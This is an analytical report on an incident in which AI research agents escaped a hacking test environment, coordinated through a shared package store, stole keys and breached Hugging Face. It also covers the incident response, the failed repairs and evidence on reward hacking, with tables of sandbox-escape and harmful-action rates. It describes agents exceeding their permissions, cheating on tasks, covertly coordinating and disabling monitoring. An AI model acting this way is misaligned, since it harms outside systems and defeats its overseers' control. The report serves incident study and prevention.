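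**Nobody was clearly responsible for deciding whether to stop the agents.** The evidence for this is indirect but fairly strong. OpenAI has promised to clarify who may pause an activity, isolate a system or approve a restart, which it would hardly need to do if this had been clear before. Employees told The New York Times that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, make many of the day-to-day security decisions, according to a Chinese summary of the newspaper's reporting (杨, 2026, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*). No public evidence shows that either of them heard about the May sighting or the June alert at the time.

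**Stopping delays research.** Months before the attack, two employees emailed senior executives to warn that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a passage in which the employees say that no extra security measures followed. A spokesperson told the newspaper that OpenAI takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns.

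Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) describes similar complaints from before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Some staff came away from talks with leaders and the board believing management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. Those complaints were mostly about outsiders stealing the company's technology.

Both news reports make it plausible that employees felt pressure not to interrupt work, but neither is about the three decisions. OpenAI also never planned to release the model behind most of the attack, so a product deadline would not directly explain why tests of that model continued.

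Stopping the run in June would almost certainly have been worthwhile. Suppose a pause takes up *C* working days, a break-in takes up *H*, and pausing prevents the break-in. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever the probability of a break-in is greater than *C*/*H*. If *C* is 5 and *H* is 1,000, staff should pause when the chance of a break-in is above 0.5%.

The break-in probably did OpenAI much more harm than stopping the run would have. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. But a team that loses a run notices the loss the same day, while the harm from a break-in falls on the whole company later, if it comes at all, so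 a person on call can easily give too much weight to losing the run.

### Challenger and the acceptance of warning signs

People can also get used to a warning. The best-known study of this is sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which examines why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 despite years of evidence that seals in its booster rockets were unreliable. A seal failed, and all seven crew members died.

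Engineers had first found heat damage to a seal after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, although the design allowed for none. They investigated and concluded that a limited amount was tolerable, and the shuttle flew again. When damage reappeared on later flights, they compared it with what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. She found that most of those involved had followed NASA's rules, and she rejected the popular view that managers had knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule.

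Laplace's rule of succession shows why this can feel reasonable. It estimates the chance that the next event will be harmful as (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of similar events so far and *h* is the number that did harm. With no earlier events, the estimate is 50%. After 10 harmless events it is about 8%, and after 50 it is about 2%. The estimate is only useful if the next event resembles the earlier ones. Challenger launched in colder weather than any earlier shuttle, and the cold stiffened the seals. OpenAI's new research model was unusually persistent, so experience with earlier models was a poor guide to what it would do.

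At OpenAI, staff who had seen many agents probe their sandboxes without obvious consequences may have come to see this as normal. That could explain the advice of June 27, but not what happened in July, because the leaders didn't know about the message board and so could not have become used to it. Another of Vaughan's ideas, structural secrecy, fits the events of July better. She used the term for the way an organisation's divisions and procedures keep people from seeing the whole of a problem, even when nobody is hiding anything.

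The analogy has several weaknesses. NASA's engineers accepted the damage over more than four years, in formal reviews, after inspecting the seals. The three decisions at OpenAI took place within six weeks and may have involved entirely different people, and OpenAI has not described any review that preceded them. Vaughan also had interviews and a large archive of NASA documents, while OpenAI has published only a few sentences on each decision. And postponing a shuttle launch is expensive, whereas a developer can stop a hacking test and run it again the next day. If OpenAI's staff did come to see the warnings as acceptable, they had less excuse than NASA's engineers.

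The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters recommended waiting for warmer weather. They could not prove that the seals would fail, and their managers overruled them. The test on June 27 also seems to have continued because nobody had shown that it was dangerous.

### Why Anthropic stopped sooner

Anthropic acted on much weaker evidence of harm. It halted all its hacking tests the day it found signs in its review that Claude had reached the internet, a day before it identified any break-ins. OpenAI's internal team had seen a similar sign in May, when an agent was online without permission.

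But Anthropic's decision was much easier. It knew from OpenAI's disclosure how serious unexpected internet access could be, and it was already searching for such access. Continuing the tests would also have been very hard to defend if another attack had followed. Nobody knows whether Anthropic would have stopped its tests in May for the same reason.

### OpenAI's new escalation rules

OpenAI now connects its chain-of-thought monitors to a system that alerts staff. The rules it published in August work as follows:

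- The system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. OpenAI describes this as a goal.
- The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour.
- Staff who receive a page may end the experiment. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

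OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds to the alert, and says it eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. In September it introduced a new process for reporting safety issues internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

Under the pause rule, staff can stop a run without first showing that it is dangerous, and must show that the alarm is false to keep it going. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, similarly argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

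OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* added more rules on November 18. OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). For research work, OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

An automatic stop could have ended the misuse on May 26 without anyone having to judge how serious it was, if the monitoring had noticed the connection. It is less clear whether the August rules would have changed the June 27 decision. That alert was accurate, and responders confirmed the scanning but apparently didn't consider it a reason to stop. A responder who thinks scanning is normal in a hacking test could call the same alert a false positive today, and the run would continue.

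OpenAI's planned severity levels could close this gap. The company plans to list the behaviours that require escalation, including unauthorised coordination between runs, which would cover the message board. IANS recommends deciding in advance when unexpected behaviour becomes an incident, and isolating the agent before investigating. For hacking tests, such a list would also have to specify where each action is allowed, because the agent is supposed to scan the practice machine.

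### The response on July 19, hour by hour

The July 19 response is a test of the 30-minute rule, because OpenAI has published the times of both the agents' actions and its own actions.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since alert |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | A security monitoring tool raises the alert | – |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a host machine | 3 hours 56 minutes |
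| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account on the package store | 4 hours 45 minutes |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| 00:55, July 20 | Responders delete the administrator account | 12 hours 52 minutes |

The new rule would have required a pause by 12:33 if the alert had paged staff immediately, or by 13:03 if notification had taken the full 30 minutes. Either way, the runs would have stopped at least an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the secrets. Nine days later, the UK AI Security Institute ended all its runs within an hour of an alert, though its exercise was much smaller.

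The alert came at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. If nobody looked at the alert until later, round-the-clock paging might have saved several hours. OpenAI doesn't say when someone first read it, so we can't tell how much of the delay was waiting and how much was investigation.

The rule would have helped only if the alert had counted as severe. The alert came from a security tool, but OpenAI describes the 30-minute pause as part of its chain-of-thought monitoring. It doesn't make clear whether the rule also applies to alerts from other tools. Even if OpenAI is right that its current monitors would have caught the agents before they breached Hugging Face, the rules still need to work when those monitors miss something.

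Staff also have to know what to pause. The alert did not name a test, and responders only later linked it to ExploitGym. If responders can't make that link within half an hour, they must either stop a lot of unrelated research or let the agents continue. OpenAI is building tools that can halt every test of a given type, or every run of a given agent, which would make a broad stop easier. Responders would still need the authority to use these tools on a Sunday morning, possibly against the wishes of the researchers whose work they interrupt.

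A slow response can also make later alerts less reliable. At 14:43, agents read secrets that included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used these credentials to interfere with the tool, but an agent that did could stop further warnings from reaching staff.

Even a quick order to stop may leave some models running. In the first hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 sections of the store that agents had used for messages. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind the attack. On July 29, OpenAI found another version from that family still in use and shut it down.

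## Why did OpenAI's repairs fail within two days?

OpenAI's July repair closed the route that agents had used to take administrator control of the package store, but it left every agent connected to a shared server that could reach the internet. About three hours after new hacking tests began, agents got online again through a different flaw. The clean-up after July 19 was far more thorough, though OpenAI still took until July 29 to find one running copy of a research model from the family behind the attack.

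### What OpenAI repaired on July 5 and 6

Responders opened the security incident at 19:50 on July 5 and had a rebuilt store running at 01:16 the next morning, less than five and a half hours later. According to OpenAI, they:

- took the old store offline and preserved its storage;
- revoked the agents' credentials and stopped giving new runs the shared login;
- blocked the parts of the store that contained the known flaw;
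- restricted the kinds of request that agents could send to the store.

These measures were effective against the problem they targeted. Agents tried and failed to regain administrator control on July 9. They succeeded on July 13, a little over a week after the rebuild, by exploiting a different flaw.

The rebuild also erased the message board, apparently by accident. Willison's chronology lists deleting the messages as one of the repair steps, but OpenAI later called it a side effect. The people leading the response did not yet know about the board, so they had no reason to look for other ways agents might leave each other messages. OpenAI acknowledges that it also did not yet understand what the agents' earlier internet access through the store meant for containment.

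Agents reached a public website at 00:06 on July 8, just under 47 hours after the rebuilt store went live. That figure overstates how well the repair worked, because hacking tests were paused for most of that time. Agents also had a new message board that afternoon.

OpenAI's table of events records three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store at 12:56 on July 6, before the hacking tests resumed. OpenAI does not say who made them. They may have come from agents already looking for a way out, or from staff checking the repair, in which case the failed attempts wrongly suggested that the repair worked.

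### What the repair left in place

In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, security engineer Horatau (2026) blames the design of the test environment more than the agents' abilities. The runs had separate containers but shared a store connected to the internet. Horatau points out that designers of modern sandboxes, such as those in web browsers, assume an attacker will eventually break out, so they add further barriers to limit the damage.

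The July repair removed the shared login but kept the rest of this arrangement. Agents still communicated by writing messages in folder names, because the rebuilt store let them create folders without logging in. Greenblatt and the other investigators understood that the software was not designed to hide users' activity from one another. Some agents noticed others installing packages before any of them had posted a message. Patching individual flaws would therefore not have been enough to isolate the agents. OpenAI needed to give each run its own store, or at least make the shared one read-only.

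OpenAI does not say whether the July repair covered the second copy of the store, which agents had also used for messages.

The store's software had other flaws that neither OpenAI nor JFrog, the software's maker, knew about. OpenAI can hardly be blamed for not patching them, but it should have expected its agents to find another unknown flaw, because it had just learned that they could find one in this software.

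The agents also had the same reason to look, because ExploitGym still included the 198 unsolved tasks. These made up 22% of the total, so if OpenAI spread its agents evenly over the tasks, about 22% of the agents were working on an unsolved one.

With that many agents, even a large improvement in security may not help much. Suppose each of 2,200 stuck agents independently has a probability *p* of finding a way out. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

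1 − (1 − *p*)^2,200

If *p* is one in a thousand, the overall chance is about 89%. A repair that halves *p* lowers it only to about 67%. To get it below 5%, OpenAI would have to reduce *p* to about one in 43,000. Real agents are less independent than this calculation assumes, since many are copies of one model and tend to try the same things. But one agent's success can be enough for all of them once they have a message board.

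OpenAI also restarted the tests with the same research model, which had learned some of this behaviour in training. Using another model might have helped, but it would not have removed the problem, because agents were already leaving messages and reaching the internet in May, before OpenAI began training the research model.

Finally, OpenAI lists no new monitoring among the measures of July 5 and 6. A package store normally contacts a limited set of sites, so OpenAI could have set an alert for any other destination. The first page agents reached on July 8 was an open-source project's public bug tracker, which is unrelated to installing packages. An alert then would have come more than three and a half days before agents first ran a command on Hugging Face's servers. Blocking such destinations would have been better still, although agents might then have looked for a permitted site that could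 forward their requests.

### The key that agents left behind

On July 13, agents stole the store's signing key, a secret it uses to recognise valid logins. Anyone with such a key can create new administrator logins. Agents left key material and code for using it in a part of the store that others could read without logging in.

On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found this material and used it to regain administrator control. From there they took control of a research cluster and obtained credentials for several other internal systems. OpenAI says the model came from the same family as its next model, Astra, but had different later-stage training. Shutting down only the model behind the Hugging Face attack would not have prevented this break-in.

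The leftover key was a consequence of slow detection. OpenAI did no clean-up between July 13 and 19 because it had not noticed the second takeover. Horatau writes that the clean-up after the first compromise left this material in place, but that is very unlikely, because the only theft of a signing key in OpenAI's table took place a week after the rebuild, and OpenAI told the outside investigators that the rebuilt store started with an empty cache.

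It still shows why eradication is harder with agents than with most human intruders. Other people seldom know where a human intruder has hidden a way back in, but agents in later runs search the same systems, often for the same reasons, and can understand what earlier agents left. Greenblatt and the other investigators also saw signs of this on the message board, which a later group of agents rediscovered after July 13. That group adopted the earlier group's method of signing messages to prove who had written them.

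A stolen signing key also makes deleting accounts less useful. In the first hours of July 20, responders removed the administrator accounts that agents had created, but an agent with a working key could have made another login. OpenAI had to replace the key or retire the server that accepted it. Deleting the copy in the store would not have been enough either, because agents had also sent a signing key to an outside site.

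OpenAI went much further this time. It wiped the machines it knew agents had compromised and started rebuilding the affected cluster, database and storage. It blocked all ExploitGym runs, at first cut off outbound network access for all research runs, and eventually removed the package store from the environment. These steps should have made the stolen key useless, though OpenAI does not say exactly when the key stopped working.

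### The model copy that OpenAI missed

Developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Any of them can be started again, so shutting down a model means finding every version in use.

OpenAI's shutdown took several attempts:

| Date | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|
| July 23 | Staff had reported all work with this family of research models shut down, and the models' files locked |
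| July 25 | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it |
| July 28 | OpenAI said publicly that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access |
| July 29 | OpenAI found another checkpoint from the family in use and shut it down |

The July 25 entry is odd because there should have been little left to stop. The July 23 report may not have covered derived models, or it may have been premature. OpenAI's public statement of July 28 may have been accurate, since it referred only to the model involved in the attack, but a reader would not have guessed that a closely related model was still running.

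OpenAI describes the missed checkpoint as "low-traffic", meaning it received few requests, which may explain why staff overlooked it. If they searched for models in the family by looking at which were busiest, they would have found a rarely used copy last. Checking everything running against a complete list of saved versions would be more reliable, but that depends on researchers recording each copy they make.

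OpenAI does not say who was using the checkpoint or what tools it had, and reports no harm from it. The copy could have been harmless, for example if someone was using it only to answer questions. Still, it ran for six days after the reported shutdown, during a closely watched clean-up. OpenAI has since moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies it found in their original locations and begun changing the encryption keys.

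### How the repair compares with standard practice

The NIST guidance by Nelson and colleagues, which supplied the definition of an incident, also describes what a response should achieve. Responders should establish what happened, find the root cause, and contain and eradicate the incident. Before declaring the recovery complete, they should verify that the restored systems are sound and working normally. The guidance does not require responders to finish one of these tasks before starting the next.

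The edition it replaced, *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (Cichonski, Millar and colleagues, 2012), warns more explicitly that attackers often return to a system they have compromised or attack other systems in a similar way. It says recovery often includes closer logging and monitoring.

By these standards, OpenAI did fairly well at containment on July 5. It took the compromised server offline the same day and, according to Greenblatt, paused some tests. It also handled eradication on that server well by doing a fresh installation, which is safer than trying to remove each account and program that agents had added.

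The analysis was much weaker. Responders found the flaw that had let agents become administrators, but the root cause was broader. Agents with unsolvable tasks had been using the same internet-connected server together for nearly two months. If the responders had established this, they probably would not have considered a patched copy of that server an adequate repair.

OpenAI has not described checking whether the rebuilt store could contain agents before it resumed the tests. An ordinary recovery check might have missed the problem, because the store was delivering packages correctly. After a human break-in, responders mainly need to know that the intruder is gone and that the old way in is closed. OpenAI was about to start tens of thousands of new agents inside the same environment, so it also needed to know whether they could get out by a new route.

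The most realistic check would have been to run a small batch of hacking agents against the rebuilt store, with the store's own internet connection cut and staff watching what it tried to contact. Instead, OpenAI restarted the full set of agents on July 7 with the connection live and nobody watching for an escape. Agents found a way out within about three hours, so a day-long trial might well have caught the flaw. But a small batch would have been less likely to find it than the full set, and a clean result could have given false confidence.

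### How often intruders return elsewhere

Repeat attacks are common in ordinary organisations. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2019* examined customers of its then parent company, FireEye, who had hired Mandiant after an intrusion and later paid for continuous monitoring. The same attackers, or others with similar motives, had targeted 64% of them again within the previous 19 months, up from 56% a year earlier. The share breached again was presumably lower, since not every targeted organisation is breached. Organisations that expect another attack are also more likely to pay for monitoring, which probably raises the 64% figure.

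Incomplete software repairs are common too. In *2022 0-day In-the-Wild Exploitation…so far*, Stone (2022) of Google's Project Zero examined 18 previously unknown flaws that attackers had used in the first half of that year. At least nine were variants of flaws that the software's makers had already patched. Stone concluded that more thorough patching and testing could have prevented at least half of the 18. The sample includes only flaws that attackers were caught using, so it does not show what share of all patches fail.

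Neither figure fairly estimates how likely OpenAI's repair was to fail. A human attacker who is locked out may lose interest, or need months to prepare another attempt. OpenAI restarted the agents itself, gave them the same tasks and put them back inside the network. That made a relapse much more likely than at a typical company, and likely to come much sooner. The Project Zero finding is more relevant, because it suggests that a skilled attacker can often find a related flaw after one is fixed. OpenAI describes the flaw behind the July 8 relapse as separate from the one it had fixed, though agents used it to make the store fetch outside pages for them, as they had before.

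### Which failures the later changes address

OpenAI's changes since July 20 deal with the environment as a whole instead of one flaw. The table compares them with what went wrong.

| What went wrong | Later change | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| All agents could reach one shared store | OpenAI removed the store and is isolating, restricting or replacing other shared services | Would have prevented the July 8 relapse by that route; agents may find another shared service |
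| The store had unknown flaws and an internet connection | Offline environments, virtual machines and two independent layers of network controls | One flaw should no longer be enough to reach the internet |
| Many tasks were impossible | OpenAI disabled ExploitGym and is training models to stop safely when a task is broken | Helps only if the training works, since new broken tasks will appear |
| Nothing raised an alarm when the behaviour returned | Broader monitoring of networks, machines and agents' reasoning, plus planned tripwires | Should shorten the delay if agents cannot interfere with the monitors |
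| Agents left a working key for others | Full rebuild of compromised systems | Fixed the July case; a future clean-up would again depend on finding everything |
| A copy of the model kept running | Restricted storage and tighter control of model files | Makes unnoticed copies less likely, provided that the list of copies is complete |

The network changes are probably the most valuable. The new rules prohibit high-risk runs from reaching the internet, even indirectly through another server. A second set of controls, outside the sandbox, is designed to keep working even if agents take over a machine or a whole cluster. If these controls work as described, an agent that repeated the July 8 escape would reach a server with no route to the internet.

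OpenAI has also started doing the kind of check that was missing in July. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes how OpenAI used its strongest models to attack the new boundaries before resuming frontier training. The problems they found included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. These closely match what agents did in July. OpenAI can fix the weaknesses it finds in such tests before they cause an incident. But the environment still had serious flaws after three months of rebuilding, so another escape remains possible.

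Several of the changes therefore depend on monitoring to catch what isolation misses. OpenAI now monitors all internal use of its models with tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). This is a large improvement, but monitors can fail for the same reason as sandboxes. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. California's attorney general cites this in a lawsuit against the company, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI responded that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge, and pointed to its stronger safeguards and published reports.

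The decision to restart is harder to fix with technology. OpenAI now decides case by case whether research work can resume, but it has not published what evidence it requires. A useful minimum would be an explanation of why the agents acted as they did and a test in which capable agents try to repeat those actions and fail. The July 7 restart would probably not have met either condition.

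## Why does the behaviour return after training is corrected?

Training can teach a model a general habit of getting around obstacles, but a correction often blocks only one way of doing so. OpenAI found that forbidden probing of its systems became more common during training of the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic corrected a cheating habit in one model in February 2026, but a later model, Claude Mythos 5, took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs of a simulated hacking test. Training fixes can greatly reduce such behaviour, sometimes to zero on a particular test, but the improvement often doesn't carry over to other situations.

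### How a shortcut becomes a habit

A training environment consists of a task, tools for doing it and a program that grades the result. In outcome-based training, the program checks only the end result. *The Off-Support Barrier* (2026), a theoretical paper on containing AI models, argues that this kind of training gives full marks to any method that passes the check, including forbidden ones, and so teaches models the general skill of finding such methods.

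OpenAI found an example when it reviewed old training records. An agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site and make the post show a particular time:

1. The site had no way to set the time, so the agent could not do the task as intended.
2. The agent explored the machine, found that its browser had administrator rights, and used them to change the time.
3. The grader gave the agent a reward.
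4. Training made the model more likely to do what had earned the reward, which included searching its surroundings for a way in.

OpenAI does not say how it repaired this environment. Removing the browser's administrator rights would have closed that shortcut, but the task would still have been impossible and the model would still have had the habit of searching for weaknesses. Agents in later runs would probably have looked for another.

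Impossible tasks are especially harmful because honest work on them never earns anything. A simplified model shows how much this matters. Suppose agents either take a shortcut or work honestly, and the odds of the shortcut change with each round of training:

odds after *n* rounds = starting odds × 2^(*dn*)

Here *d* is how much higher the shortcut scores than honest work, on a scale from 0 to 1. On an impossible task *d* is 1, so the odds of an agent taking the shortcut double every round. If agents start by taking the shortcut in 1 of every 1,000 attempts, they would take it in half of all attempts after about 10 rounds. If honest work succeeds 80% of the time, *d* is 0.2 and the same rise takes about 50 rounds.

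Suppose the developer blocks this shortcut but leaves the task impossible. A second shortcut that agents initially take once in 10,000 attempts, a tenth as often as the first, would reach half of all attempts after about 13 rounds, only about three more than the first needed. Real training is far less regular, and a model may never find a second shortcut. Still, repairing or removing the task should work much better than blocking one shortcut at a time.

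OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but new ones appear as it trains more capable models on more complex tasks. Unstable infrastructure and small configuration mistakes also make it hard to ensure that every task is solvable. Some flaws are predictable. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies eight kinds of flaw that recur in tests of agents and turns them into a checklist for test designers.

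Other developers have the same problem. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK AI Security Institute tested five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks, and all five cheated.

### What OpenAI found in its tests and training runs

Being scored on a test does not change a model, so the agents that attacked Hugging Face must have learned most of their habits in training. The 198 unsolved tasks in ExploitGym seem to have triggered these habits. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

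Some of the 198 tasks may be very hard rather than impossible. ExploitGym's creators suspected that some of its tasks were impossible, but OpenAI's figures do not separate these from the very hard ones. The difference probably mattered little to the agents, which rarely gave up on any task. OpenAI also let some agents reason for much longer than its products allow, to measure their full ability. Agents with more time to reason were more likely to probe the sandbox and join the board.

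To find out where the habits came from, OpenAI reviewed chains of thought from the training runs that contributed to the incident. Cheating became more common over those runs, though most of it was finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. Forbidden probing of infrastructure also rose during one of the runs that produced the research model. OpenAI's graph covers only part of that run, so it does not show whether the rise continued.

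The message board may have come from a skill that OpenAI taught on purpose. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and it thinks they generalised this to improvised channels when the tool was switched off. During the run that OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly flat while the more serious kind rose sharply, so a developer tracking only the overall rate would have missed the change.

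OpenAI had also trained the research model while the package store still offered a message board and a way onto the internet. Agents could earn a reward for using either to finish a blocked task. The July repair changed the store but not the model, and on July 8 agents built a new message board.

This sequence suggests but does not prove that training with the channel open contributed to the relapse. Agents had also occasionally improvised channels while OpenAI was training other models. OpenAI has not reported a direct test, which would be to train the same model twice, once with the channel open and once with it closed.

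### Anthropic's rollback and freeze

In February 2026 Anthropic undid three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview. Staff had noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had apparently generalised from training environments that did mention one. It also kept adding excessive disclaimers, which exploited a reward meant to encourage honesty.

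In February Anthropic restarted from a checkpoint saved before the model had learned these habits. It also changed the training environments, since the old ones would probably have taught the model the same habits again. Restarting is more thorough than training against a habit, which may only suppress it in the situations that the new training covers. But restarting is practical only if staff notice the problem early. Anthropic did not detect an earlier model's tendency to reward hack, that of Claude Sonnet 3.7, until late in training.

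That spring, while its checks on new environments were falling behind, Anthropic also discovered that it had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's chain of thought in a fraction of its training runs. This can teach a model to hide its reasoning, which would make later cheating harder to detect.

In April Anthropic stopped all changes to its production training environments for about a month. Staff rebuilt the underlying software, set a common specification for tasks and rewards, and asked the people responsible for each environment to test it. They flagged more than 10% of the environments for reward hacks, broken tasks or configuration mistakes, and reinstated each one only after repairing it.

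Some flawed environments stayed in use because the monitors missed them or reviewers wrongly dismissed the flags. Suppose a developer has 1,000 environments, of which 100 are flawed. If its monitors flag 90 of these and reviewers wrongly dismiss 9 of those flags, 19 flawed environments remain in use. The model could then still learn to cheat from about one environment in fifty, even though each check was 90% reliable.

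Anthropic does not say how many flags its reviewers dismissed, or why, but it is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. It hypothesizes that the flaws left after the clean-up contributed to the 2026 break-ins, and suspects that the clean-up prevented worse ones.

### The experiment with 80 exploitable environments

To test the first part of that hypothesis, Anthropic trained a model on 80 of its own flawed environments. Models had cheated in some of them during real training runs, and reviewers had found that the others could be exploited. Anthropic then tested the model in simulated situations, some of which drew on the Hugging Face attack and the UK AI Security Institute's incident. Another AI model made up the result of every action, so nothing real was at risk.

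The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked both internal and outside systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, give advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader, and get around safety monitoring to cheat. Anthropic ran the hacking simulations on the same model from before this training and on several of its public models, and none behaved as badly.

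Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 9, 2026) reports results from a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. The agent received a hacking task that it could not complete honestly, and it could find a message board with notes from other agents. A version of Claude Opus 4.8, trained to reward hack, attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while eight production models never did.

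The error bar on the 38% spans roughly 26% to 52%, about what 19 attacks in 50 runs would give. If Anthropic also ran each production model 50 times, zero attacks would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. That would be far below 38%, but much too high for a developer that runs thousands of such tests.

Anthropic's experiment is much stronger evidence of cause than OpenAI's review of old records, because Anthropic compared the same model before and after the training. But this model trained on a concentrated set of flawed environments, while ordinary training mixes them with many sound ones. The experiment does not show how many flawed environments it takes to produce a dangerous habit.

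Reward hacking also does not fully explain Mythos 5's behaviour. Anthropic found milder forms of the biased reasoning behind the model's attack in about 2% to 3% of its training episodes, but they did not become more common as training continued. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause.

### How newer models behave in similar situations

Anthropic also built two broader simulations. In the first, an agent attempts a hacking exercise that it can solve only by going outside the permitted targets. Anthropic counts a run as severely harmful if the agent does something like fake an identity, plant malicious code, deceive a person or break into an outsider's system, and it reports the rates of such runs out of 150. The second gives the agent ordinary programming and data work that it cannot finish without probing or breaking its sandbox.

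| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempted sandbox escape in ordinary technical work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are far better than Mythos 5 in the hacking exercise, but no better than Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7. Mythos 5 was unusually bad, so comparing only with it overstates the progress. Attempts to escape the sandbox have fallen more consistently.

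A correction can also be uneven. Mythos 5.1 made no recorded escape attempts during ordinary work, but it took severely harmful actions in a third of the hacking runs.

The percentages probably overstate how often the models would do this in practice. An automated auditor adapted each situation to draw out bad behaviour, and Anthropic does not know how often real work involves an impossible task or unclear permission. In every harmful run, the agent also said it believed that at least part of the situation was fake, which was true. But Mythos 5 had said the same about real systems, so a model that behaves badly only when it believes it is in a simulation is still dangerous.

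Mythos 5 did poorly partly because Anthropic left out training environments it had already prepared as a correction. In these environments, a legitimate obstacle made the task impossible, and the model earned a reward only by accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version with the environments and another without. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and weak evidence suggested that the environments made the model lazy. Anthropic chose the second version, and is now reasonably confident that leaving the environments out was a mistake.

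A later experiment supports that view. Anthropic took a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's training and continued training it on more of these alignment environments. It scored the model's tendency to reason its way around rules, from 1 (best) to 10. The average fell from about 5.2 at the checkpoint to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the final Mythos 5. Such training evidently helps, but developers will be tempted to drop it if users dislike the result.

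### How well the corrections work

The hundredfold drop in attacks on infrastructure under OpenAI's product setup suggests that clear instructions can greatly reduce harmful actions without retraining. Anthropic saw a similar effect when it replayed part of Opus 4.7's attack. The model acted against the real company in about 69% of unmodified replays, in 23% when the company's system displayed a notice forbidding access, and in none when the instructions forbade it. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four real break-ins had specified which systems were off limits.

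But instructions don't remove the underlying tendency. A model that behaves well in a product can misbehave again when a researcher runs it with a shorter prompt, and the July attack happened under those conditions. OpenAI's hundredfold figure is therefore weak evidence of whether its training has improved.

GPT-6 Astra is a better test of that because OpenAI released it after the attack. OpenAI said it had trained Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests and respect safety restrictions more reliably. According to the AI newsletter Transformer, Astra scored 0.0% on OpenAI's test of cheating under conditions like those behind the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI also reported Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall.

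The UK AI Security Institute found the opposite in a different situation, described in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). It had only asked the agents to complete a hacking test, but some tried to plant malicious code in unrelated software projects. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that Astra carried out a full attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. GPT-5.5 never did, though the Institute tested it less.

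Astra often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this reply as approval, even after noting that no person had written it. When the Institute stated more plainly that anything not listed was out of scope, full attacks in the ten most provocative scenarios fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

Both sets of results can be right. OpenAI may have corrected the kind of cheating it already knew about without changing how Astra behaves when it finds another way to cheat. Some of the increase may also reflect skill, since a more capable model is more likely to complete an attack it begins. Astra may also have recognised that it was being tested in either case, which the Institute acknowledges could explain part of its results. On September 9 OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that observing no failures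 does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

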